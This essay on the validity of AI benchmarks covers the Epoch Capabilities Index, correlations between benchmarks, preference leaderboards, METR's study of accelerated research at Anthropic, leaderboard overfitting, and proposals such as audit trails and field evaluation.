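Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale for comparing models over time. A simple average wouldn't work because few models have been tested on the same benchmarks, and a model tested only on easy ones would get a misleadingly high average. Ho and colleagues, who developed the index's method, had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

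Their method estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, using the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if a third model has scores on both of their benchmarks.

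The scale needs a fixed point, so Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a set of common-sense language puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. On that scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula predicts scores of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande, and 1% and 68% on an imaginary harder benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and an α of 5. The same difference in capability produces a gap of ten percentage points on one test and 67 on the other, which is why they wanted a scale that didn't depend on any single benchmark.

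### The case for a single number

The formula gives each model only one capability. Ho and colleagues admit that this can't be strictly true, but there is a good argument that it is close enough to be useful, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis by Ryan Kearns, reviews earlier measurements of how strongly scores on different tasks correlate and adds a new one. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.56 in a study of 29 models on HELM and 0.73 in Ilić and Gignac's study of 591 models on a different leaderboard. Kearns found an average of 0.64 among 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks, which ranged from detecting sarcasm to naming a shape from the code that draws it.

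Psychologists noticed the same pattern in people more than a century ago, and explained it with a general factor of intelligence. The standard tool for this is the latent factor model, which treats each score as the result of an ability that nobody can observe directly. With a single ability, and everything measured in standard deviations from the average, the model is

score = loading × ability + everything else

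A test's loading is how strongly it depends on the ability. If everything else that affects the scores is unrelated from one test to the next, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. Ilić and Gignac found a general factor with an average loading of 0.81, so two typical tests should have a correlation of about 0.81 × 0.81, or 0.66.

We could then use an index to predict results on tests that nobody has run. If a model's general ability is two standard deviations above average, we would expect it to score about 1.6 standard deviations above average on a new test with a typical loading. That prediction would typically be off by about 0.6 of a standard deviation, compared with about one standard deviation if we knew nothing about the model.

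The index passes one test of this kind, in which Ho and colleagues used it to predict time horizon, the length of task that models can complete. It explained 85% of the variation among models left out of the fitting, compared with 62% for the median single benchmark. Their formula gives GPT-4 a time horizon of about four minutes and GPT-5 about three hours, which matches the estimates of METR, the group that introduced the measure. An index also reduces the effect of a fault in any one benchmark. For example, a developer who has trained on the answers to one benchmark will gain much less on an index of 38 benchmarks than on that benchmark.

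### Are the tests measuring different abilities?

The same correlations make a profile of scores less informative. If all the columns in a ten-column table rise and fall together, the table may contain much less than ten separate pieces of information, and the column labels may be misleading.

Psychologists check in two ways whether a test measures the ability it is named for. Tests meant to measure the same ability should agree with each other (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Suppose two mathematics benchmarks have a correlation of 0.8. If each has a correlation of only 0.4 with a history quiz, that is some evidence that they measure a distinct mathematical ability. If each also has a correlation of 0.8 with the quiz, they may only measure how well a model does on benchmarks in general.

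Some correlations in Kearns's data match what the tasks have in common. Two tasks that both involve looking up facts in a list, one about penguins and one about coloured objects, had a correlation of 0.93. The correlation between a task about sports and a logic puzzle about liars was only 0.11. But Ilić and Gignac couldn't get an acceptable fit when they tried to sort their tests into separate abilities borrowed from research on people, such as reasoning and quantitative knowledge. They ended up with the general factor and one mixed factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

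Differences in model size could explain the general factor without any appeal to human intelligence. In a school with pupils aged five to 16, reading scores will correlate with running speed because older children are better at both. Similarly, larger language models, meaning those with more adjustable values, tend to do better at nearly everything. When Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicts, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

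Kearns then built a statistical model in which size affects abilities, which in turn affect scores, allowing for measurement error in the scores. It fitted the data better than a standard factor model, even after a penalty for its extra complexity, and the dominant factor, apparently a proxy for size, disappeared. To test the new model's predictions, Kearns hid one of the 19 tasks at a time and estimated the AI models' abilities from the rest. He used the weaker 80% of AI models to learn how those abilities relate to the hidden task, then predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. His predictions were more accurate than those of an existing method that summarises scores without allowing for measurement error.

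A few underlying abilities can predict scores on a test that wasn't used to estimate them. But all 19 tasks were multiple-choice questions from one collection, so this is weak evidence that the abilities would predict whether a maintainer accepts a patch. The method also requires each model's size, which the companies behind the leading models usually don't disclose. A correlation of 0.48 is still substantial, so size can't fully explain why good models tend to be good at many things.

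### What an average hides

Even a useful overall capability score leaves out differences that matter to some buyers. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall score predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which includes images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues see this as weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated on code and Google on images. A firm that wants a model to read maps would be better off using the GeoBench score than the overall score.

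People also disagree about what they want. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a leaderboard from Prolific, a company that recruits people for research. For the leaderboard, 23,404 people in the United States and Britain chatted on any topic with two anonymous models at once, sending at least three messages, each of which went to both models. Each person then picked a winner or declared a tie overall and on four qualities: task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, and trust and safety.

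Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall among the 28 models, with a 95.6% probability of being the best. It also ranked first on all four qualities, so weighting them differently would be unlikely to change its position. The ranks of the models below it varied much more from one quality to another. For example, Grok 3 was second for task performance but eighth for both communication style and smoothness.

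The ranking also changed with age. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, about twice the shift for ethnicity or politics. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports a similar problem in votes from Chatbot Arena, where different groups of voters often disagree about which of two models is better.

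A high probability that a model is best does not imply wide agreement, though the two are easily confused. Suppose 52% of people prefer model A to model B. After 10,000 votes, the standard error is half a percentage point, so we could be almost certain that A is ahead, although 48% of people would rather have B.

Adding a column for a quality doesn't guarantee that the column is informative. Petrova and colleagues found that people declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety 65% of the time, compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner. The models may have been about equally trustworthy, or the conversations may have revealed too little to tell them apart. A typical conversation had only six turns, and most everyday topics give a model little opportunity to do anything dangerous. A buyer who sees a "trust" column may assume that the model was tested under pressure, when people mostly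 watched it answer ordinary questions.

### When every test leaves out the same thing

An average of many tests can also miss something important because every test misses it. To see how, suppose that what each test measures equals the true value plus two unrelated gaps, one shared by all the tests and one peculiar to that test. Averaging d tests shrinks the separate gaps but leaves the shared one alone. The completeness of the average is

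1 / (1 + s + u/d)

where s is the variance of the shared gap and u is the variance of each separate gap, both divided by the variance of the true value. Here are two invented sets of ten tests:

| | Completeness of one test | Correlation between two tests | Completeness of the average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly shared gap (s = 0.5, u = 1) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Separate gaps only (s = 0, u = 1.5) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.87 |

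The tests are equally good individually, but the set whose tests agree more makes the worse index, because part of what they agree on is unrelated to value. Even a thousand tests from the first set would not raise its completeness above 0.67. A strong correlation between benchmarks can therefore occur whether they form a good index or all miss the same things, and someone has to examine the tasks to find out which.

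Many AI benchmarks share the constraint that a computer has to be able to mark them. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, a critique of METR's time-horizon measure, quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work. A program scores every task, which rules out most tasks that need judgement about what a good result would be. No task requires working with other agents, few limit the resources a model can use, and few punish mistakes.

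### Twice as fast, but at what?

The shared blind spot matters for a 2026 study in which METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining whether the company's AI research had sped up. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

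Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores on that index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks". According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement.

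The result also depends on which models are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate is 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from every developer, and that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

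Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, which mostly involve programming and mathematics. Developers can use reinforcement learning in those subjects because computers can check the answers. The paper cautions that progress may not have sped up as much where answers are harder to check. On another benchmark, which doesn't let models use outside tools, Epoch saw no acceleration, although it had too little early data to be confident.

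*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmark data usually show which model is better but not how much better. In Ho and colleagues' original data, leading models gained a steady 0.55 units or so a year on the index. Their formula translates each year's gain into a time horizon 7.6 times as long. A model that starts at three hours would reach about 23 hours after one year and about 170 after two, a gain of 20 hours followed by a gain of about 150. The models rank in the same order on both scales, but progress speeds up only when measured in hours. A doubling of the index's rate of growth is a real change in its trend, but it doesn't mean that the models became useful twice as fast.

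Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can handle. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often its agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could complete half of METR's test tasks that would take a person 12 hours. These figures are consistent with Naam's argument, but they aren't directly comparable, because the two organisations tested different models and estimated human working time in different ways.

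Naam also argues that the gap is growing. Even so, a success rate that doubles in seven months is fast progress on real work, so the benchmarks correctly indicated the direction. OpenAI's figures also show why separate scores for each task can be more useful than an average. Its agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. A manager who knew only the average would delegate too little of the monitoring and too much of the serving code.

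### Running out of hard tasks

The tests behind an index also have to be hard enough. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, had described one cause in April. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of where its ability ended. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The previous leader's estimate, about half as long, falls inside that interval, so Lee concluded that the apparent speed-up might be a statistical accident.

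An index handles this better than a single benchmark, because evaluators can add harder tests and keep the old ones for comparison. But new tests take time to become informative. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since few models have done well on them yet. The index is therefore most reliable for older models, which many tests can tell apart, and less reliable for the models buyers are currently choosing between.

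### Why a fuller leaderboard can be easier to overfit

Publishing more scores also gives developers more feedback to react to. The Ladder leaderboard announces a result only when it clearly beats the previous best, and revealing so little keeps the test set reliable. Allouah and Duchi asked whether this protection still works when a leaderboard has several criteria and users can choose their own weights for them.

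They give an example with three submissions, which in terms of scores on two tasks looks like this:

| Submission | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| Second | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Third | 10 | 90 | 50 |

If the leaderboard tracks only the average, the third submission sets no record and its developer learns almost nothing. But for a user who cares only about task 2, it is the best so far by 30 points. A leaderboard that serves this user has to report that result, and reporting it reveals something about the hidden questions.

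If there is one ranking and each new record must beat the last by one point, there can be only about 100 records. With ten criteria that users look at one at a time, there can be about 1,000. If users can mix the criteria in any proportions, the number of records can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. A developer can use each record to adjust the next submission, as in the majority-vote attack on an ordinary leaderboard.

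Allouah and Duchi's main theorem gives the number of hidden questions needed to keep the best scores accurate in the worst case. For k submissions and d criteria, with the required accuracy fixed, the number grows in proportion to

- log k, if the number of criteria stays fixed while submissions increase
- √k, once d is at least some constant times log k

Going from 10,000 submissions to a million multiplies log k by 1.5 but √k by ten. A few criteria are enough to reach the √k case, because the natural logarithm of a million is only about 14, though the theorem doesn't give the constant, so the real threshold could be some multiple of that. Between the two cases, the bound grows exponentially with the number of criteria. Hiding the scores and naming only the approximate winner doesn't avoid the √k bound.

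To see whether this could happen on real benchmarks, they attacked saved results from four of them. They picked two existing models with different weaknesses and created thousands of "routers", each of which sent every question to one model or the other at random. They submitted these to a leaderboard that used part of the questions, kept the routers with favourable feedback, and combined them by majority vote into a final router. None of these steps improved either model. They then tested the final router on questions the leaderboard hadn't used.

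They compared two kinds of feedback. One revealed only new records for the overall score. The other revealed a router's score on every task, unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on all of them and better on one. A false winner is a final router that came first on the leaderboard's questions but not on the fresh ones:

| Benchmark | False winners with task scores | False winners with overall records only |
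|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100% | 61% |
| Average | 95% | 49% |

The final router never came first on the fresh questions in 250 trials per benchmark. Task scores made the attack more successful every time, by anywhere from 12 points on LiveBench to 98 on HELM Lite. A leaderboard with a single score was safe only on HELM Lite.

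Requiring a clear improvement before revealing anything reduces false winners. On HELM Capabilities, a margin of half a point cut them to 67% with task scores and 8% with overall records. Larger margins reduced them further but also began to hide real improvements.

This was a deliberate attack, with 32,768 submissions on three of the benchmarks and 2,048 on LiveBench. Developers trying to build a better model don't submit thousands of random combinations of old ones, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. The Kaggle competitions, where reusing a hidden test set did little harm, are a reason for optimism, but they ranked people by a single score, so we can't tell from them what happens when developers respond to ten scores. AI companies also have much more money at stake than most Kaggle teams, and they can run a public benchmark's questions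 themselves and see which ones their model got wrong.

To find out, researchers would have to trace which comparisons led developers to make which changes, then test the resulting models on fresh questions. In the meantime, a leaderboard could offer a few fixed rankings, such as one for programmers and one for translators, instead of letting users mix the criteria. It would then need fewer hidden questions, but a user who wants a model to translate programming manuals might not find a ranking that fits.

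## Which decisions a score can support

The same score can be good evidence for one decision and poor evidence for another, so a benchmark's validity depends on how someone wants to use its scores. Someone who builds a ranking for programmers has at least thought about who will use it, but benchmark scores often reach people the makers didn't have in mind.

Specialists in educational testing have argued about this for a century. The American professional standards for testing now define validity as how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a particular purpose. Shepard (2016), an education researcher, defends this definition because it treats interpretation and use as one idea. For example, a reading test may be good for finding pupils who need extra help but bad for deciding which teachers to dismiss, even though the questions and marks are the same.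 Messick had earlier argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that construct validity should even cover the social consequences of using a test.

Some theorists object that including a score's use in its validity confuses what the score means with whether people should act on it. A thermometer, for example, measures temperature whatever anyone does with the reading. The two sides disagree mostly about what to call validity. Under either definition, a company buying an AI coding tool needs an argument that the measured skill will help with its own code and that the consequences of being wrong would be acceptable.

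### Compass and certificate

In *Compass and certificate* (2026), the Stanford computer scientist Koyejo named two uses of a score. Developers use a score as a compass to check whether they are moving in the right direction, while a certificate gives other people a reason to trust the system. A compass can work even if the scores are too high or too low, as long as better systems still score higher, as they did when researchers replaced the ImageNet photographs. A certificate usually needs the scores themselves to be accurate too.

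Koyejo separates who acts on a score from how they read it, which allows four combinations. These examples all use a coding score:

| | Score read as a direction | Score read as a level |
|---|---|---|
| **The builder acts** | Continue the better of two training runs | Hold back any model that scores below 80% |
| **Someone outside acts** | Buy the tool with the higher score | Let the tool change code without human review |

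He thinks problems arise when people move a score from one cell to another without collecting the evidence the new use requires. He also thinks this is why arguments about benchmarks rarely end. Both sides can be right, because researchers are defending the score as a compass while critics are attacking it as a certificate.

The distinction goes back to the philosopher Michael Scriven, who separated formative from summative evaluation in 1967. *Revisiting and Expanding Scriven's Fallacies About Formative and Summative Evaluation* (Clinton and Hattie, 2024) traces the terms to his dispute with the psychologist Lee Cronbach. Cronbach thought that evaluating a school course was most useful while its developers could still change it. Scriven called this formative evaluation, and argued that summative evaluation, which judges the course at or near the end of its development, could be just as valuable.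 In a well-known analogy, the evaluation is formative when the cook tastes the soup and summative when the guests taste the same soup. Clinton and Hattie stress that the difference lies in the purpose of the evaluation, not in the test.

Koyejo adds that mistakes in the two uses harm different people. A builder who misreads a score usually loses a training cycle, a risk she chose to take. When an unready system passes a summative test, the people it harms usually had no part in the testing. Regulators have the hardest job. A company can try a tool for a month before relying on it, but a regulator often has to act after the harm or demand public evidence in advance. If it demands evidence, developers will optimise for whatever threshold it sets.

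Koyejo concludes that formative work "runs fine on a rough signal". But Scriven considered it a fallacy that formative evaluation can be less rigorous, because inaccurate corrections during development can send the whole project in the wrong direction. Koyejo is probably right about any single choice, but Scriven's warning matters when a team makes hundreds of choices with the same score. If the score slightly favours code that is harder to read, each choice does little harm, but the finished model may write code that nobody can maintain.

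### One score, three decisions

Suppose a model solves 80% of the 500 tasks in a coding benchmark. Three people want to use this result. A researcher is choosing between two training runs, an engineering manager is buying a coding tool, and a director wants to stop having people review the tool's patches. They need different things to be true:

| Decision | What has to be true | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
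| Choose a training run | The lead isn't luck | Repeated runs, compared task by task |
| | Neither run had more practice on similar tasks | Records of the training data |
| | The gain carries over to other work | A second set of tasks that nobody optimised for |
| Buy a tool | The ranking holds for this company's code | A trial on the company's own past bugs |
| | The whole product is better, not only the model | Tests of the product as sold |
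| | The benefit exceeds the price and the reviewing time | A pilot that records costs and hours |
| Drop human review | The unreviewed patches are good enough | Blind expert review of a large random sample |
| | Serious failures are rare enough | Thousands of patches, followed for months |
| | Somebody will notice if the work or the model changes | Continued spot checks and a way to undo patches |

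The researcher's other training run scored 77%. With a standard error of 1.8 points on the gap, the three-point lead is not statistically significant at the usual 95% level. But if she had no earlier reason to favour either run, there is about a 95% chance that the leading run is better at such tasks. She has to continue one of them, and they cost the same, so she should choose the leader. That choice doesn't depend on whether the true level is 80% or 60%.

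The researcher has more reason to worry that the gain won't carry over to other tasks. Evtikhiev, writing for the software company JetBrains, reports that models improved dramatically on the coding tasks his team trained them on, but often showed no gains on other benchmarks or on slightly different tasks in the same code. If the researcher's leading run had more training on tasks like those in the benchmark, its lead may disappear on other tasks.

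The manager could test both tools on 60 bugs that her company has already fixed. If one tool solves 45 and the other 36, the gap is 15 points. The standard error on that gap is about 8.4 points if we treat the two sets of results as independent, or about 6 if the tools tend to fail on the same bugs, with a correlation of 0.5. Her test is therefore much less precise than the public benchmark, but it is closer to what she wants to measure. Price can also reverse the ranking. A tool that solves 80% of bugs at $4 per attempt costs $5 per solved bug, while one that solves 75% at $1 per attempt costs about $1.33.

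Some companies build their own benchmarks. Fortune (2025) describes one that Salesforce made for the work its customers do, such as finding potential buyers and summarising service cases. The article also lists practical requirements that a company can overlook without realistic tests. A model may respond too slowly for live conversations, or it may not run on the company's own computers when data rules require it to.

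The director needs the most evidence, because rare, expensive faults can determine whether dropping review saves money. Suppose review costs $50 per patch, and 20% of patches have faults that each cost $100 to repair later. Without review, those repairs cost an average of $20 per patch, so dropping review would save money if there were no other faults. But if one patch in a thousand also destroys customer data at a cost of $200,000, the average cost rises by $200 per patch. Reviewers who catch only half of both kinds of fault would then prevent an average of $110 of harm for every $50 spent.

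The director can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about the one-in-a-thousand failure. A set of 500 patches would contain no such failure about 61% of the time, and if one did occur, the tests might miss it. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand, he would have to examine about 3,000 patches and find no serious failure. At 100 patches a week, this would take 30 weeks, and the supplier might replace the model before he finished.

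### What people say they do with scores

*More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks in their work or decided against using them. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. Everyone used benchmarks to compare models, but researchers trusted the results more than the others did. One researcher said that a paper in their field wouldn't get published unless its method beat the benchmark. Product and policy workers usually wanted further evidence before making an important decision.

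A low score was more likely to rule out a model than a high score was to get it approved. One engineer described a very bad result as a "hammer blow" that could end a project. Giving more weight to low scores is a sensible way to use an incomplete test, because a model that can't fix simple bugs probably can't do harder programming either, but success on simple bugs doesn't prove that a model can handle harder work.

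Several participants struggled to interpret individual scores. One asked whether 70% to 80% on a legal benchmark was good enough, or whether a firm should wait for 95% or 99%. He pointed out that the answer would change if human lawyers scored only 60%. Another compared a score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but is little help in judging whether one person is healthier than another. Some had built tests for their own work. People in all three groups still wanted human evaluation, though many found it expensive.

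One developer said he had never seen anyone base a critical decision on a benchmark, but his experience may not be typical. Hardy and colleagues coded ten interview passages as describing a decision made directly because of a benchmark result, 14 as describing some influence and two as describing none. Interviewees may also prefer to describe themselves as careful. The researchers recruited partly through their own contacts, and relatively few participants had rejected benchmarks. Koyejo's essay cites the study in support, but he was one of the researchers, so the two aren't independent.

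Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists, five of them doctoral students, for *The Trust Paradox*. All eight distrusted leaderboards but still used them as rough guides. One called a ranking "a prior to somehow limit my search space", meaning that it helped him decide which models to try, but he didn't rely on it to make the final choice.

People can sensibly use weak evidence for a small decision, so this isn't really a paradox. The claim that all eight interviewees did so also seems too strong, because five of them knew little or nothing about leaderboards before the study. In a count of themes, only three described using rankings to narrow their options. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from people they knew. Leaderboards might still have influenced them indirectly through colleagues who had read one, but we can't tell from the interviews how often that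 happened.

Seven of the eight wanted leaderboards to show what models cost. All eight preferred rankings based on human votes over fixed benchmarks, partly because they found votes easier to understand. One didn't know what a score of 68% or 72% on MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, would mean. All three specialists in language processing said reviewers expected comparisons with the best models, while those in human-computer interaction and in systems and privacy felt no pressure to use top-ranked models. With one to three people per field, this difference is only weak evidence of a wider pattern.

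### What benchmark papers offer as evidence

People who want to use a score responsibly depend on what the benchmark's makers tell them. Bean and colleagues examined how much the makers disclose. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and searched the titles and abstracts for benchmarks of language models, which left 2,189. They used an AI model to narrow these to 522, from which 29 experts chose 445 and answered questions about each.

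Most of the papers (78%) defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, means different things to different people. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and about 41% used at least some artificial ones. Just over half of the papers (53%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. About a third compared models with people, and only 16% used statistics to compare models.

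Choosing tasks for convenience can bias a benchmark in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues mention a mathematics exam that pupils take without calculators. The exam uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it wouldn't predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

They make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

- Define what the benchmark measures and what it leaves out.
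- Keep other skills, such as following a strict answer format, from affecting the score.
- Choose tasks that represent the whole range of interest.
- Explain the limits of any data taken from older tests.
- Check whether models have seen the answers, and keep some tasks secret.
- Report uncertainty and use statistics to compare models.
- Study the mistakes that models make.
- Justify the claim that the benchmark measures something that matters.

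They apply these to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and judge it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems. They think more evidence is needed to treat the score as a measure of logical reasoning.

The review covers only conference papers, so it would miss a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified, which a company released without a conference paper. Usually only one expert read each paper in full. Bean and colleagues also didn't test whether benchmarks that follow more of the recommendations better predict how models perform in use. That seems likely, but checking it would require comparison with results such as maintainers' decisions or randomised trials.

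### The case against "general" benchmarks

Raji and colleagues argue that some benchmarks can't be repaired in this way, because no finite set of tasks can measure a general ability. Their paper's title comes from a children's book in which the puppet Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms hold an odd selection of things, with one room just for carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

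The workshop version of the paper makes the same complaint about ImageNet and GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of language tasks. GLUE covers only English, and its makers chose the tasks after informally asking colleagues. ImageNet would contain very different pictures if its makers had searched in Hindi. Making a dataset larger doesn't remove its makers' choices, and calling it general can hide them. Companies then cite the scores in their marketing as evidence that products will work.

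Koyejo cites this paper as the standard example of critics who attack the misuse of benchmarks as certificates and conclude that benchmarks are broken. That is a little unfair, because Raji and colleagues accept that competition on ImageNet led to major advances. They also contrast general benchmarks with narrower ones, such as those for machine translation, which researchers can check against a practical task. Raji later joined the team that reviewed the 445 benchmarks. The critique also applies to benchmarks used as a compass, since researchers who want machines to understand language could spend years improving on tasks that have little to do with understanding.

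A defender of benchmarks can reply that even an arbitrary selection of tasks may help people choose between models, because scores on different tasks tend to rise together. But the tasks could all leave out the same thing.

If specific benchmarks replaced general ones, a hospital, a court and a translation agency would each have to pay experts to write and check the tasks, which could take months. It would also be harder to compare a model tested for the hospital with one tested for the court. No one has proved that researchers would make faster or more useful progress with many narrow targets than with a few broad ones.

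### When people have to decide what success means

Lotfi, Iranmanesh, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, worry that benchmarks discourage some research. They distinguish questions with an answer in the world, such as whether a photograph contains a bird, from questions where people must first agree on what counts as success. For example, people have several conflicting ideas of what it means for an AI system to be safe or to share human values. If researchers settle on a convenient measure too early, they may get better at it without ever finding out whether it was the right one.

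The paper also uses the biological idea of exaptation, in which a trait that evolved for one purpose becomes useful for another. For example, jaw bones in the ancestors of mammals became part of the ear. Ideas can also become useful for new purposes, but only if somebody preserves them. In 1997, two researchers published the LSTM, a type of neural network with a form of memory. Other methods did better on the benchmarks of the time, and the LSTM received little attention for years before it became the basis of voice assistants.

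Lotfi and colleagues would keep benchmarks but add other ways for research to succeed. Conferences could rank papers separately for novelty and for benchmark results and accept the best from each list. Conferences could also choose partly at random among papers of similar quality, and funders could support work that takes longer to produce results.

Neural networks survived, and benchmarks eventually helped them win, so a sceptic could say that the examples prove the opposite. Lotfi and colleagues reply that we can't observe the ideas that disappeared, just as biologists can't tell which extinct species would have been useful. They point to evidence that AI research has become less varied, but admit that computing costs and the influence of industry may also be responsible. This is a reasonable argument for some precautions, though it doesn't measure the loss.

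Their proposals would take up reviewers' time and divert money from work with more predictable results. They would also make papers harder to compare, which is partly intended. Nobody has shown that such a system would produce more important discoveries, and finding out might take decades, as it did with neural networks. The argument is also much weaker for bug fixing, where people agree on much of what counts as success, than for alignment.

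### Publishing an audit trail

Ganhotra proposes a more limited fix, which he sums up as "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each score would come with an account of how people checked the tasks, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the benchmark's makers did about leaked answers, and how much uncertainty remains. The leaderboard would also show a second score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. He wants companies to meet the same standard when they advertise results from private benchmarks.

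For the model that scored 80%, the trail might show that reviewers found faulty tests in 80 of the 500 tasks and signs of memorised answers in another 40, and that the model scored 74% on the remaining 380. The director would learn that some of the headline score may not reflect skill. The new score is slightly less precise, with a standard error of about 2.3 points instead of 1.8, but it better measures how well the model repairs code.

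AI companies already disclose some of this. Ganhotra found a note about memorisation beside a coding score in OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.5, and a similar footnote in Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.7. But when OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, it published the overall finding without saying which tasks were broken, so outsiders couldn't calculate a score on the remaining tasks.

Careful audits are expensive. In that audit, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task. If five people spent half an hour on each of 250 tasks, the audit would take 625 hours, or about four months of one person's work. At $100 an hour, it would cost $62,500, which is little for a leading AI company but a lot for a university group. Academics may also get little credit for this work. One researcher told Hardy and colleagues that conferences are likely to reject a paper that presents a new benchmark without a new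 method.

An audit trail preserves comparability better than the other remedies, because everyone can keep using the same tasks. However, openness can conflict with keeping the answers secret. Another of Hardy's interviewees said his company keeps its test data private to stop models from training on it. An independent auditor could inspect private tasks and publish only the findings, but readers would have to trust the auditor.

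We also don't know whether buyers would read the trail or let it change their decisions. Even a perfect audit would mainly show that the tests are fair and the answers haven't leaked, so the manager would still need to find out whether the tool works on her company's code.

### Watching people use the systems

Others would put more effort into field evaluation, which studies what happens when people use a system. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, describe plans for FRAME, a forum at Virginia State University that would do this on a large scale. They compare benchmarks to clinical trials, which test a drug under controlled conditions, and argue that AI also needs something like epidemiology, which follows whole populations.

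FRAME would give thousands of volunteers realistic tasks to do online with commercial AI systems. The volunteers could use a system however they liked, and would report where they corrected it, worked around it or gave up. A program would run the same tasks without people. If the program's results looked much better than the volunteers', this would suggest that a benchmark was missing problems that arise in use. FRAME would then regularly publish figures on matters such as rework, accessibility and whether AI saves people time.

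A transport company, for example, could help design tasks in which people plan routes and notify passengers of delays. The results might show which steps the AI system can do alone and which a dispatcher still has to check. Such results would address the director's question much more directly than a score on public bugs.

It would also cost more than rerunning a benchmark. If 2,000 people were each paid $20 to spend an hour on the tasks, the payments alone would come to $40,000 per system. Researchers would also have to write the tasks, recruit people and analyse their reports, then repeat much of this when a new model came out. Shared tasks would allow some comparison between systems, but a company that sponsors tasks about routing may learn little from results about education, and results from different groups of volunteers may not be comparable.

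The white paper describes FRAME's design but gives no results showing that it works. Volunteers in an online study don't have a boss, a deadline or customers, so they may behave differently from employees. To protect the volunteers, FRAME would also replace dangerous situations with substitute tasks, so its results would be less direct evidence for the decisions with the most at stake. Schwartz and Waters don't want the published figures to become new targets, but if buyers rely on them, developers will have a reason to optimise for them. To find out whether the figures are worth collecting, researchers could test whether they are better than benchmark scores at predicting what happens in companies that adopt a system.
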